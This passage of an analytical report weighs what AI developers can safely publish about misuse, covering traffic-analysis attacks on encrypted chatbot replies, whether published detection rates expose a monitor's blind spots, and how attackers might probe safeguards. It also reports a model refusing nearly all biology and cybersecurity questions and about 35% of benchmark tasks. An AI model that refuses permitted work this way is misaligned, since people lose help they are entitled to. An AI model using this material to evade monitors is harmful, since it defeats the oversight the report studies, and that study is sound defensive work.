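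The resulting list of concepts and noisy totals is the "semantic plan". A language model turns it into prose, and a separate checker rejects any draft that mentions a concept outside the plan, changes a number or gets a ranking wrong. If every draft fails, the system fills in a fixed template. The checker is meant to stop the model from adding claims that the data doesn't support. Privacy doesn't depend on it, because the model receives only protected totals.

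Razeghi tested the method at ε = 1, a much stronger guarantee than any of Urania's settings in the table. Each test used 2,000 to 5,000 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, beauty product reviews or restaurant reviews. A model gave the summaries 4.7 to 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.7 to 4 for an imitation of Urania. These averages come from only three summaries each. The model also compared each summary with the protected figures behind it, not with the original texts, so a summary could score well and still leave out most of what people wrote.

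None of the texts were chatbot conversations, which are often longer and cover several subjects. The summaries read much like tables in sentence form. One listed moderate support for the theme of incorrect information on credit reports and low support for identity theft and debt collection. Summaries based on ordinary noisy tables of keywords scored 5 for faithfulness on all three datasets. A developer that already has a list of misuse categories might therefore do just as well by publishing the noisy table itself.

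Fixed concepts have an advantage over the groups that Clio and Urania produce, which change from one run to the next. If "fake tax refunds" means the same thing in every report, readers can see whether the total is rising.

A developer could combine the two approaches to keep the list up to date, using a Clio-like system internally to find a new scam in one half-year and adding it to the list of concepts for the next. The formal guarantee would cover the people counted in the second period, but not those whose conversations had suggested the new concept, so someone would still have to check that the concept's name didn't identify any of them.

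## Can someone watching network traffic undo the protection?

Noise, suppression and filters protect only what the developer publishes, not what others already know about its users. An internet provider can see when each customer uses a chatbot, and researchers have shown that it can sometimes work out what a conversation is about from the size and timing of the encrypted messages. This technique, called traffic analysis, can't recover the true counts behind a noisy table, but it could identify someone counted in the table.

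Nobody appears to have used network traffic to undo the protection on published AI misuse data. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks on chatbot traffic, and none of the attacks it describes uses a developer's published figures. The idea that a misuse table could help someone watching traffic is an inference from experiments on chatbot traffic and from a similar problem that the Tor Project, which runs an anonymity network, found in its own statistics.

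### What encryption leaves visible

A chatbot's answer usually appears a word or so at a time, because the developer sends each piece as soon as the model produces it. Encryption makes the pieces unreadable but barely changes their length. Someone watching the connection can't read the word "laundering", but can see that a piece about ten letters long arrived a few hundredths of a second after the previous one. A whole reply produces a long sequence of sizes and pauses, and replies on the same subject tend to have similar sequences.

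According to Microsoft, the observer could be a government working through an internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. An internet provider also knows which customer the connection belongs to. Microsoft suggests that worried users connect through a VPN, which hides the destination from the internet provider but reveals it to the VPN company.

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes the leak as a by-product of efficient design, not a flaw in the encryption. A developer could largely prevent it by sending each reply in pieces of equal size at fixed intervals, but replies would arrive more slowly and use more bandwidth.

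In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to guess the words of a reply from their lengths. The model accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's replies and identified the topic of 53%. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, responded by adding filler of random length to each piece of a reply.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 versions of a question about it to 28 models, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained software on the sizes and timings of the replies to 80 of the versions and tested it on the other 20.

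The software scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a measure where 100% is perfect and guessing scores about 50%. The lowest score was 71%, for an Amazon model.

Nearly half the conversations that McDonald and Bar Or collected were about money laundering, a far larger share than in real traffic, so they projected the results if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. For 17 models, an observer could catch between 5% and 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. For eight of those models, the observer could catch half of the target conversations without a false alarm.

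These projections rest on a small test, and Microsoft warns that the amount and variety of its data limit them. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of correct matches falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would cause that drop. The 100% figures therefore seem to mean that the software raised no false alarms in that sample, which is too small to show how it would do on 10,000 conversations.

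The test questions were also harmless, such as whether money laundering is a crime. The experiment doesn't show whether an observer could recognize a request for help with laundering money, which a model might refuse.

### The fixes and what they left exposed

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to introduce fixes, and several never responded.

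OpenAI's fix adds random text to each piece of a reply to disguise its length. This is on by default, but companies that build products on OpenAI's models can turn it off to save bandwidth, according to the company's documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both easy to attack and hard to protect.

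| Defence | Attack's score without it | Attack's score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens (word-sized pieces) at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Mixing in fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake messages doubled or tripled the traffic. Now that Microsoft adds random text, it no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own service. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

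However, random text doesn't hide timing. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the summary of an earlier attack that used timing to distinguish specific messages to ChatGPT and Claude, or to infer the user's language. Many products also lack the fix. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot application and found full defences in only one. They could still recover much of the content of medical and legal conversations.

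The 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is more relevant to misuse because one of its six prompt categories is "adversarial requests". The researchers ran ten openly available models on their own server and trained software to recognize a prompt's category from the encrypted reply. The software was right for 67% of prompts it hadn't seen, compared with 17% for guessing. It recognized 71% of the adversarial requests, but the researchers' figures imply that it also labeled about 7% of the other conversations adversarial. If one conversation in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one in 1,000 of those labels would be correct.

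Pouryousef and colleagues also tried two simple defences: rewording the prompts and varying how random the replies were. They tested these against software that identified the model rather than the category. Its accuracy fell from 93% to between 70% and 89%, depending on the defence.

An observer might recognize a refusal more easily than a topic, since refusals are often short. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports an attack that told refusals from answers with about 95% accuracy on a very small model, using only how long the reply took. The attack was unreliable on a larger model, and it required running software on the same machine as the chatbot. An internet provider can also time replies, but this experiment doesn't show how well timing would reveal refusals over a network.

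### How a published rate strengthens a suspicion

Suppose an observer has a detector that catches 90% of conversations about money laundering and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. A detector with that false-alarm rate would have about a one in ten chance of classifying 2,300 unrelated conversations without a mistake, so the assumption is not pessimistic. The table shows what it would find in a million conversations.

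| Share of conversations on the topic | Number on the topic | Correct matches | False matches | Chance that a match is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, an observer who accused everyone the detector matched would be wrong 11 times out of 12. If the developer then published a table showing that the rate in a particular town that week was 1 in 100, a match from that town and week would be 90% likely to be correct.

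A rule against small cells wouldn't prevent this, because the town's figure could be 500 conversations out of 50,000. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent it either, because the town's rate would be almost the same if any one customer were left out.

An internet provider might be able to estimate the rate without the table by counting its detector's matches, but only if it knows the detector's false-alarm rate. The detector would produce about 1,090 matches per million conversations at the low rate and 9,990 at the high rate. That false-alarm rate could be quite different in real traffic, though. If the detector wrongly marked 1% of conversations, it would produce about 10,000 matches even at the low rate, and hardly any would be correct. The published table would show the provider whether the rate was low or high.

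The observer could also wait for the same customer to match again. If both conversations were on the same subject and the detector's mistakes were independent, a second match would raise the chance from 8% to about 99%. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, since a bank employee who often asks about accounting rules might set off the detector every time.

A table is therefore most useful to someone who sees too few conversations to estimate the rate, such as an employer watching an office network. That observer still needs a detector trained for the right provider. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of traffic analysis, along with the need for a place on the network to record from.

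The developer can reveal much less by publishing rates for large areas and long periods, because a bad week in one town barely changes those averages. The half-yearly totals from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show the share of conversations on a topic in any one place.

### Matching exact times with stored records

Exact times could identify someone without any detector. Suppose a developer publishes a log of three flagged messages from one account in a certain town, with the minute each was sent. An internet provider that keeps connection records can look up which customers were using the chatbot at those times.

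If 20,000 of its customers in the town use the chatbot, and 1% are using it in any given minute, the first time leaves 200 candidates. The second leaves about 2, and the third will probably leave only the person who sent the messages. This assumes that people use the chatbot at unrelated times. Many use it during working hours, so in practice the list would shrink more slowly.

If the log gave only dates, and half of the customers used the chatbot on any given day, three dates would still leave about 2,500 candidates. Giving only the month would rule out almost no regular users. Another reason to leave out exact times is that they show an attacker how quickly the monitor works.

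The date of a ban could also help identify the banned customer, because their chatbot traffic may stop that day. The provider could search for customers who used the chatbot every day until then and not at all afterwards.

Delaying publication also helps. If the provider deletes its records after six months, it can't match them with a log published after seven. A delay also prevents an observer from using the log to start recording suspects while the misuse is still going on. But it doesn't protect against a government that stores records indefinitely, as coarser times do.

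### How Tor publishes its own statistics

The Tor network hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several volunteer-run computers called relays. The entry relay has the user's address, and the exit relay has the destination. Tor publishes statistics about its relays, so its developers have had to consider what an observer could learn by combining those statistics with network traffic.

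*Reporting Relay Bandwidth Less Often*, by the Tor developer teor (2017), explains how an attacker could use relays' published traffic statistics to find a hidden website's entry relay. The attacker repeatedly downloads a large file from the site, then looks for a relay whose published traffic has jumped. At the time, relays reported their traffic for every four hours. With 24-hour totals, an attacker needs about six times as much extra traffic to double a relay's figure, and has to wait longer for each reading. Tor switched to 24-hour totals the following month. In *relay*, a note accompanying the new code, Goulet (2017) said the change was meant to reduce the risk of such attacks.

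Relays could also publish an update whenever their bandwidth changed by more than a factor of two, as often as every 20 minutes. Tor increased the minimum gap between these updates to three hours. An AI developer that issued a notice as soon as it detected something unusual would have a similar problem, because the publication time would reveal when the event happened even if the notice contained no times.

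The longer interval made Tor's public graphs less detailed, so teor advised relay operators to view detailed ones on their own computers. Another participant asked why Tor didn't choose several days or a week. The answer was that going beyond 24 hours would have required major changes to another part of the system.

Tor's user counts follow similar rules. Relays discard users' internet addresses and report only their countries, according to the Tor Project's *Collecting, Aggregating, and Presenting Data from The Tor Network*. The Tor Project's *Extra-info document format* sets a standard period of 24 hours and specifies rounding each country's count up to a multiple of eight, so any count from 1 to 8 appears as 8. In one case, it states that the rounding is "to hamper traffic analysis". For statistics on hidden websites, Tor uses both rounding and Laplace noise, and publishes the settings.

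Loesing (2009) explains in *Including Network Statistics in Extra-Info Documents* that nobody must be able to combine information about who enters the network with information about what leaves it. Relays therefore leave out figures for any type of exit traffic that makes up less than 0.1% of their total. Tor Metrics, Tor's statistics site, doesn't offer hourly user counts because the data needed "might put users at risk". Its graphs omit the latest two days only because the data is incomplete, so Tor isn't a precedent for delaying publication to protect privacy.

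The Tor Research Safety Board advises people who study the Tor network to consider data held by third parties when they assess risks. For an AI developer, that would include internet providers' records.

A developer could copy Tor's rounding, but a 24-hour period would be too short for most misuse tables. The March table has only three hacking accounts in Malta for the whole month. A daily version would reveal the date of each flag, even if every 1 were rounded up to 8.

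## Could published figures show attackers what a monitor misses?

Rounding, noise and longer reporting periods can help hide an individual in published figures, but they do much less to hide a weakness in a monitor, because a weakness affects thousands of cases at once.

Suppose a developer tests its monitor by planting 5,000 tax-refund scam conversations, and the monitor flags 3,000 of them, or 60%. If the developer adds the noise it would use to protect a user, with an error of ±6, the published count will usually fall between 2,994 and 3,006. That puts the detection rate between 59.9% and 60.1%, so any reader can still see that the monitor misses about two scams in five.

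Differential privacy isn't designed to hide the 60% in this example, because that figure doesn't depend on any one person's data. The developer's staff wrote the conversations, so there is no user to protect. Suppressing small cells doesn't help either, because neither 3,000 nor 5,000 is a small count.

The developer could blur 60% into anything from 40% to 80% by adding far more noise, with an error of ±1,000 (an ε of about 0.003), but the figure would then be useless to honest readers too. Repeated tests would also weaken the protection. If the developer ran the test every month with new noise and the monitor didn't change, the average after a year would be accurate to about five percentage points.

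The developer could hide the weakness only by using broader categories, delaying publication or publishing nothing. Suppose the developer also plants 45,000 tests of other kinds of misuse, and the monitor catches 95% of them. A single rate for all the tests would be 91.5%, which shows that the monitor misses some misuse but not which kind. If the developer also published the rates and test numbers for all the other categories, readers could work out the weak category's 60% rate by subtraction. Delay helps if the developer uses the time to improve the monitor. Publishing nothing always hides the weakness, but it gives customers and regulators no information.

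### What an attacker could infer

A list of detection rates by type of misuse is less helpful to attackers than it looks, because most of them already know what they want to do. A fraudster won't switch to nerve agents just because the monitor is worse at detecting that kind of misuse. The list would help attackers more if several developers published rates for the same kind of fraud and measured them in the same way, because attackers could then compare developers.

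Breakdowns by product or language are more sensitive than breakdowns by topic, such as nerve agents, because an attacker can often switch to a product or language with a low rate without changing their aim.

Even then, an attacker can learn little from an average about any particular attempt. If the monitor had a 60% chance of catching each attempt independently, someone who made five attempts would have only about a 1% chance of escaping detection on all of them. But a monitor that misses one scam email will probably miss the next one like it. A 60% average could mean it catches some versions almost always and others almost never, and the average doesn't show which versions it misses.

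Counts from live use are harder to interpret than test results. If a developer flags five accounts in every 1,000 in one language and one in every 1,000 in another, its monitor may be weaker in the second language, or people using that language may misuse the product less. Planting the same tests in both languages shows whether the monitor is weaker in one, so the test results would be more useful than live counts to both the developer and an attacker.

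A sudden change between reports can also suggest that a monitor has started missing more. Suppose the number of accounts flagged for fraud falls from 2,000 to 1,000. If the amount of fraud hasn't changed and all the flags were correct, the monitor now catches at most half of it, and less than half if it missed some before. An attacker might reasonably suspect a new blind spot, but the number could equally have fallen because the developer stopped flagging harmless conversations.

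Real safeguards have changed by more than this for reasons unrelated to the amount of misuse. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 85% drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks came from an effort to reduce false positives, and that Anthropic still bars sensitive work such as virology. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models because OpenAI chose cautious settings. In a table without notes, these changes could look like a sharp fall in biological misuse and a tenfold rise in hacking.

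Both companies announced their changes, so attackers would have learned little new from a table. A large unannounced change is more of a problem because the developer needs to explain it so that readers don't misunderstand the figure, and an explanation such as "we had been missing these cases since March" could reveal more than the figure itself.

### What two system cards disclose

Developers already publish a lot about their safeguards in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed its card in November.

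Anthropic tested the model on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It counted a response as harmless if the response didn't help with the harm requested. It also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered the model towards something harmful. The table compares the model on the API, through which other companies build products, with the model on Anthropic's chat site, where it receives extra safety instructions.

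| Claude Fable 5.1: share of tests handled safely | API, without extra instructions | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, all 16 areas | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single requests, child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% |
| Single requests, disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Longer conversations, child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Longer conversations, suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |

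The most revealing figures compare the two products. On single requests, the model gave a harmful response about 11 times as often on the API (5.33%) as on the other product (0.47%). This breakdown could help an attacker choose a product, but companies building on the API need it too. Anthropic urges them to add their own safety instructions, and without the figures they would have little idea how much difference those instructions make.

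The figures don't show what the monitor misses, because Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time and later checks that it applies to live conversations. With those checks, a user who got a harmful answer could still lose their account. Some of the results are also imprecise, such as the 60% score for longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, which has a margin of error of 14 points either way. Anthropic warns against comparing such scores between subjects because it grades each subject by different rules.

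Anthropic combines its single-request results across the seven languages and doesn't tabulate most of the 16 areas separately. But it names the areas that account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the previous model, starting with illegal drugs. It also describes the kinds of conversation in which the model's judgment tends to weaken. An attacker could probably learn more from those descriptions than from another decimal place in the table, so a developer that checks only its numbers before publication could overlook the most useful clues.

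Anthropic reports how well its classifiers detect harmful cybersecurity requests, but it combines all the categories into one figure. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale, so the combined figure hides very little. It would hide more if the result were 91.5%. A separate comparison in the card shows that another Claude model's safeguards did not catch everything in one specific test set.

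OpenAI scores biology requests separately by severity. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests in the company's tests and 97.0% of "dual-use" ones, which could serve legitimate research or a weapon. An outside tester, SecureBio, found that Astra refused only 82.9% of the requests it thought the model should refuse. OpenAI tested the model alone, while SecureBio tested it with additional safeguards, so SecureBio's result should have been higher. The difference must come largely from which requests they chose and how they graded the answers. An attacker can't tell from either figure what would happen to a particular request.

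The card also reports how well OpenAI's misuse monitor performed on difficult biology and cybersecurity cases, including conversations that the company's investigators particularly wanted it to catch. But OpenAI describes the whole safeguards section as a public summary of an internal report that contains details it considers unsuitable for release, such as "information potentially useful to attackers". OpenAI showed its detailed biological attack scenarios to some trusted outsiders but not to the public, and it left out the risk thresholds at which accounts face restrictions or a ban.

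OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the model's August update, gives scores for eight categories of forbidden content. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.997 for nonviolent illegal behaviour and 0.765 for gore. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its earlier models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the gore score doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of users' requests for gore succeed.

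All six models in the table scored 0.906, 0.925 or 0.943 for extremism. Those scores match 48, 49 or 50 correct out of 53, so the test set probably had about 53 cases. With that many cases, a score of 0.906 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. An attacker who chose between models because one scored 0.906 and another 0.943 would be relying on a difference of two conversations.

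Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of its assessment of severe risks. The *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of the redactions and describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. When a report has visible gaps, readers at least know that something was withheld, which they could not tell from a shorter report without gaps.

### How much can attackers learn by testing?

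The main argument for openness is that attackers can test a service themselves. Fable 5's launch gave some evidence for this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave only the overall rate of under 5% of sessions, but outside testers soon had more detailed results without needing a published table. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, which compares models on practical tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators found that it refused about 35% of tasks on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam.

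However, those testers were measuring refusals, which anyone can see, whereas a monitor's flags are normally invisible to the user. Someone testing a monitor has to wait for a warning or a ban, may not know which conversation caused it, and can't tell whether the monitor missed the others or hasn't acted yet. Publishing refusal rates therefore reveals less to attackers than publishing the monitor's detection rates.

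Testing a monitor also puts an attacker's accounts at risk. To measure a 60% detection rate to within ten percentage points, an attacker would need about 90 test conversations, and the monitor would flag about 55 of them. If each flag led to a ban, the attacker would lose about 55 accounts to learn one rate for one product. The developer could also study the flagged conversations and perhaps connect them to the same person. An attacker who read the rate in a published table would lose no accounts and leave no trace.

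It isn't clear how much the cost of replacing banned accounts deters attackers from testing a monitor. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in half a year suggest that some people can open new accounts cheaply, although the company doesn't say how many people were behind them. A published table would probably most help less experienced attackers who can't afford many tests. A well-funded team could run its own tests, and would need to anyway, because the table wouldn't show whether its particular approach worked.

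OpenAI's testing supports the case for some secrecy. OpenAI gave its internal testers access to the model's reasoning and to confidential safeguard policies, and reports that this made weaknesses easier to find. Four outside firms could also see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request, and OpenAI says this let them probe for weak points far more systematically than ordinary users could. Those firms still found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. Both the internal testers and the outside firms had much more information than a published percentage would provide, so the testing doesn't show that publishing percentages would be dangerous.

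### Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of openness often cite a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key, which the army can easily change. Modern encryption follows this rule, and experts are suspicious of any company that keeps its encryption method secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle suits a misuse monitor less well than encryption, because a monitor has no key that the developer can replace after a leak. Its settings and mistakes are spread throughout the system, and it will always miss some cases. The principle is a good reason not to build a monitor that works only while attackers know nothing about it, but it doesn't mean the developer should publish a list of the monitor's current weaknesses.

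Software companies usually fix known weaknesses before publishing the details. OpenAI did this with flaws that Astra found in other organizations' software. It reported them to the software's maintainers but left the product names and technical details out of the system card, because some systems might still lack the fix. The same approach could work for a detection rate if the developer can raise it quickly. But while programmers can often fix a software flaw completely, a monitor might improve from 60% to 70% and stay there for years, so a developer that waited until the weakness was gone might never publish the rate.

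Research on software flaws supports both sides. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș studied flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them, and found that attacks using a flaw rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. But Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues found in 2010 that software makers released fixes considerably sooner once a flaw was public. A detection rate is much vaguer than the description of a flaw, so publishing one should help attackers less. It could still put pressure on a developer, since customers can understand "misses 40%" without technical knowledge.

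Secrecy removes that pressure. A developer whose monitor catches 60% of scams has both security and commercial reasons to keep that figure private, and outsiders can't tell which matters more. Without the figure, a bank choosing a chatbot for its staff might pick the weaker product, and a regulator might not know to ask questions.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that limited the model's help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. After complaints, the company apologized in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives, but called this "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then updated the system card to describe a visible safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model.

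Anthropic said that after the change it would have to block more harmless requests until it improved its classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to get around. This is the developer's judgment, not a measurement, but it is more believable because it counts against Anthropic's own decision to be more open.

The hidden version of the safeguard had affected only 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organizations, but these figures did little to reassure users who had just learned that the company had kept it from them. Many people on Twitter refused to believe that the rate was as low as 0.03%. Mowshowitz argued that the damage to trust was much wider, because anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage.

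### The airport tests

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, a figure the government had not intended to publish. The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs the checkpoints.

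The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, reassigned the TSA's acting head the same day. He also ordered new training for screeners and further tests of the scanning equipment. He complained that such figures "never look good out of context", since the testers' job is to look for weaknesses. The department already knew about the failures and had begun to respond before the leak, but afterwards it had to answer for them in public.

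The leaked figure didn't include which airports had failed, what the investigators had carried or how they had hidden it, so an attacker learned that screening was poor in general but not how to defeat it. The greater danger was probably that the leak would weaken deterrence, because someone who had assumed that screeners caught nearly everything now knew otherwise. No publicly known attack relied on the figure, but this is weak evidence that the leak was harmless, since attacks on US flights are rare and few attackers explain how they planned them.

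The inspector general repeated the tests in 2017. The public summary listed the screeners, their equipment and their procedures as sources of weakness but left out the failure rate. A source told ABC News that 80% was "in the ballpark". If so, screening had improved since 2015 but was still very poor, and the public could not have learned either fact from the official summary.

A chatbot's detection rate would be riskier to publish than the airport figure in one respect, because a banned fraudster can often open another account, while an airport attacker has one chance and faces prison after failing. But the airport figure was much worse than most developers would have to report, and a failure of airport security could kill hundreds of people at once.

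### Reporting in ranges

The US government already requires companies to report some figures as ranges because it believes exact ones would help adversaries. This rule covers orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand limited customer records without a judge's approval. OpenAI reported receiving 0–249 of these requests in total from July to December 2025, affecting 0–249 accounts, but it gives exact figures for ordinary government requests.

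The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 offers several reporting formats to companies that are under an order to keep such requests secret.

| Period covered | Detail | Width of range | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | Separates letters from FISA orders, and content from other data | 1,000 or 500, depending on the detail | About six months for FISA orders |
| Half a year | One total for all requests | 250 | None |
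| A year | One total for all requests | 100 | One year |

A company can report a narrower range only if it gives less detail or waits longer. OpenAI's 0–249 matches the range for half-yearly totals, and Anthropic's 0–99 for 2024 matches the range for yearly totals. In the more detailed formats, a company must also leave out its first FISA order for a new product for 540 days, so that people can't learn from a report that surveillance of the product has just begun.

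Twitter challenged these limits. In April 2014, before the law existed, it sent the FBI a draft report with more precise figures, and the FBI refused to let it publish them. Twitter sued that October, arguing that the government was violating its right to free speech. The government replied that exact figures would show adversaries which services it watched, how closely, and how that changed over time, so they could move to a service it watched less.

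A federal court ruled for the government in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the decision in March 2023. The appeals judges applied a demanding test for restrictions on speech and found that the limits met it. They relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers couldn't see. In January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The government's argument applies fairly well to detection rates, since an attacker could also use them to choose a service. But in Twitter's case the government wanted the secrecy, and Twitter had to convince judges to let it publish. Those judges could at least examine the government's evidence. An AI developer that wants secrecy can leave a detection rate out, and customers have to take its word that publishing the rate would be dangerous.

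Critics of the ranges object mainly that the lowest one includes zero. A company that received no requests publishes the same range as one that received 249, so readers can't tell whether it received any. Twitter wanted to be able to say that it had received none of a particular kind. But the ranges still set an upper limit. OpenAI's figures mean that these requests affected at most 249 accounts in half a year, a tiny share of its users.

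A company that has never received a national security request can say so, because it is under no secrecy order. But if it drops that statement after the first request arrives, readers can guess why. Reddit stated in its report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter or a FISA order. The next report omitted the statement, and many readers concluded that Reddit had received one. Its CEO, Steve Huffman, told users that he had been advised not to say anything either way. Similarly, if a developer publishes detection rates only when they are good, attackers could infer that a missing rate is poor. The developer should therefore decide what to publish before it sees the results.

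For detection rates, a developer could publish a minimum instead of a range that starts at zero. In the example with planted tests, it could truthfully state that its monitor catches at least 50% of cases in every category. This would rule out a complete failure without showing which category was weakest. It would also hide a fall from 95% to 55%. If a rate later dropped below 50%, the developer would have to admit it or withdraw the statement, and readers would notice that it was gone, as Reddit's readers did.

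## How much should a report on a misuse case or incident say?

A developer can reveal a weakness in its safeguards by describing a single case, even if it never publishes a detection rate. It might mention that it found an account only after a journalist's tip, or that its model refused a request until the user reworded it. The description can also expose people, because it includes details that a table of statistics would leave out. But a description without details is of little use, because a security team can't act on knowing only that someone used a chatbot to break into a company.

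### Two threat reports compared

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on September 10 and is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which followed on October 8, covers two influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion).

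| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | The "most notable and novel" from December 2025 to August 2026, in seven areas of harm | Two operations that hid behind fake journalists or a fake research centre |
| Actors | Code number, suspected country or employer, sometimes a company name or online alias | Country of origin and a nickname for the operation |
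| Victims and targets | Mostly by sector and region, with some prominent targets named | Mostly by country |
| Technique | Each stage of the operation, often with technical traces | What the accounts used ChatGPT for, and what they did without it |
| Scale | Numbers of targets, records or fake accounts | Number of articles placed, and a rating for impact |
| Dates | A month or season for some cases, only the overall period for others | A month for at least one episode |

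Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic chose its cases to be representative, and Anthropic says so. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an operation that apparently failed to shift public opinion. OpenAI considered it significant because the China-based operators had targeted OpenAI itself and the construction of US data centres. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of published cases whether misuse is rising.

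Anthropic often explains how it found a case. A tip from OpenAI led it to a political campaign in Kenya, and a tip from a research group led it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Disclosing the tips credits the people who helped, but it also suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't caught these accounts. That information is probably out of date, because Anthropic then built detections for both operations' behaviour.

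Its admissions about safeguards are more revealing. In one case linked to Chinese security services, Claude refused to write a surveillance report but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied across many sessions. Claude refused two Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many of their requests to build the surveillance software. An attacker can learn from this which kind of request succeeded. Anthropic says it is using such findings to develop new safeguards, but does not say whether such requests would now be stopped.

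Both companies also rate the impact of influence operations by category. Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale. The lowest of its six categories covers content that stays in one community on one platform, and Anthropic's ratings range from One to Four. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Like a range in a table, a category shows the public roughly how far the material spread without revealing to the operators which of their posts the company traced.

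More exact figures often come from the misusers themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that seemed to involve hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but warns that these numbers come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. The Russian operators in the October report mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. A developer that repeats such figures should say where they came from, as both companies do in several cases.

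### Details that identify people without naming them

Suppose a report describes an unnamed suspect as a computing student in a certain province who interned at one named company and is applying for a particular job at another. If the province has 50,000 computing students, one in 500 interned there and one in 20 of those interns is applying for that job, only five people fit the description. A classmate or a recruiter could probably pick out the right one.

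Anthropic describes a suspect in an espionage case in about this much detail. It describes another as a former editor-in-chief of a named state news outlet, a post that few people have held. These details help show that the activity had links to the security industry or a government. But describing the first suspect as "a student with experience in the security industry" would support much the same conclusion and fit thousands of people.

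Readers may also match a description to the wrong person. Anthropic's confidence in its attributions varies, and in one surveillance case it has only low confidence that the actor was a contractor rather than a state agency. A person wrongly identified this way can't use the appeals process, because Anthropic never banned them.

Victims can be just as easy to recognize. Anthropic doesn't name an airline that was breached, but says the intruders reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Few airlines are that large, and fewer will have reported a breach around that time. A company may have to tell its customers about a breach anyway, so being identified might do it little extra harm. The risk is greater for a teacher whom Chinese operatives profiled. Anthropic gives the teacher's type of job and the religious movement their college is affiliated with, which could be enough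 for people around the teacher to identify them.

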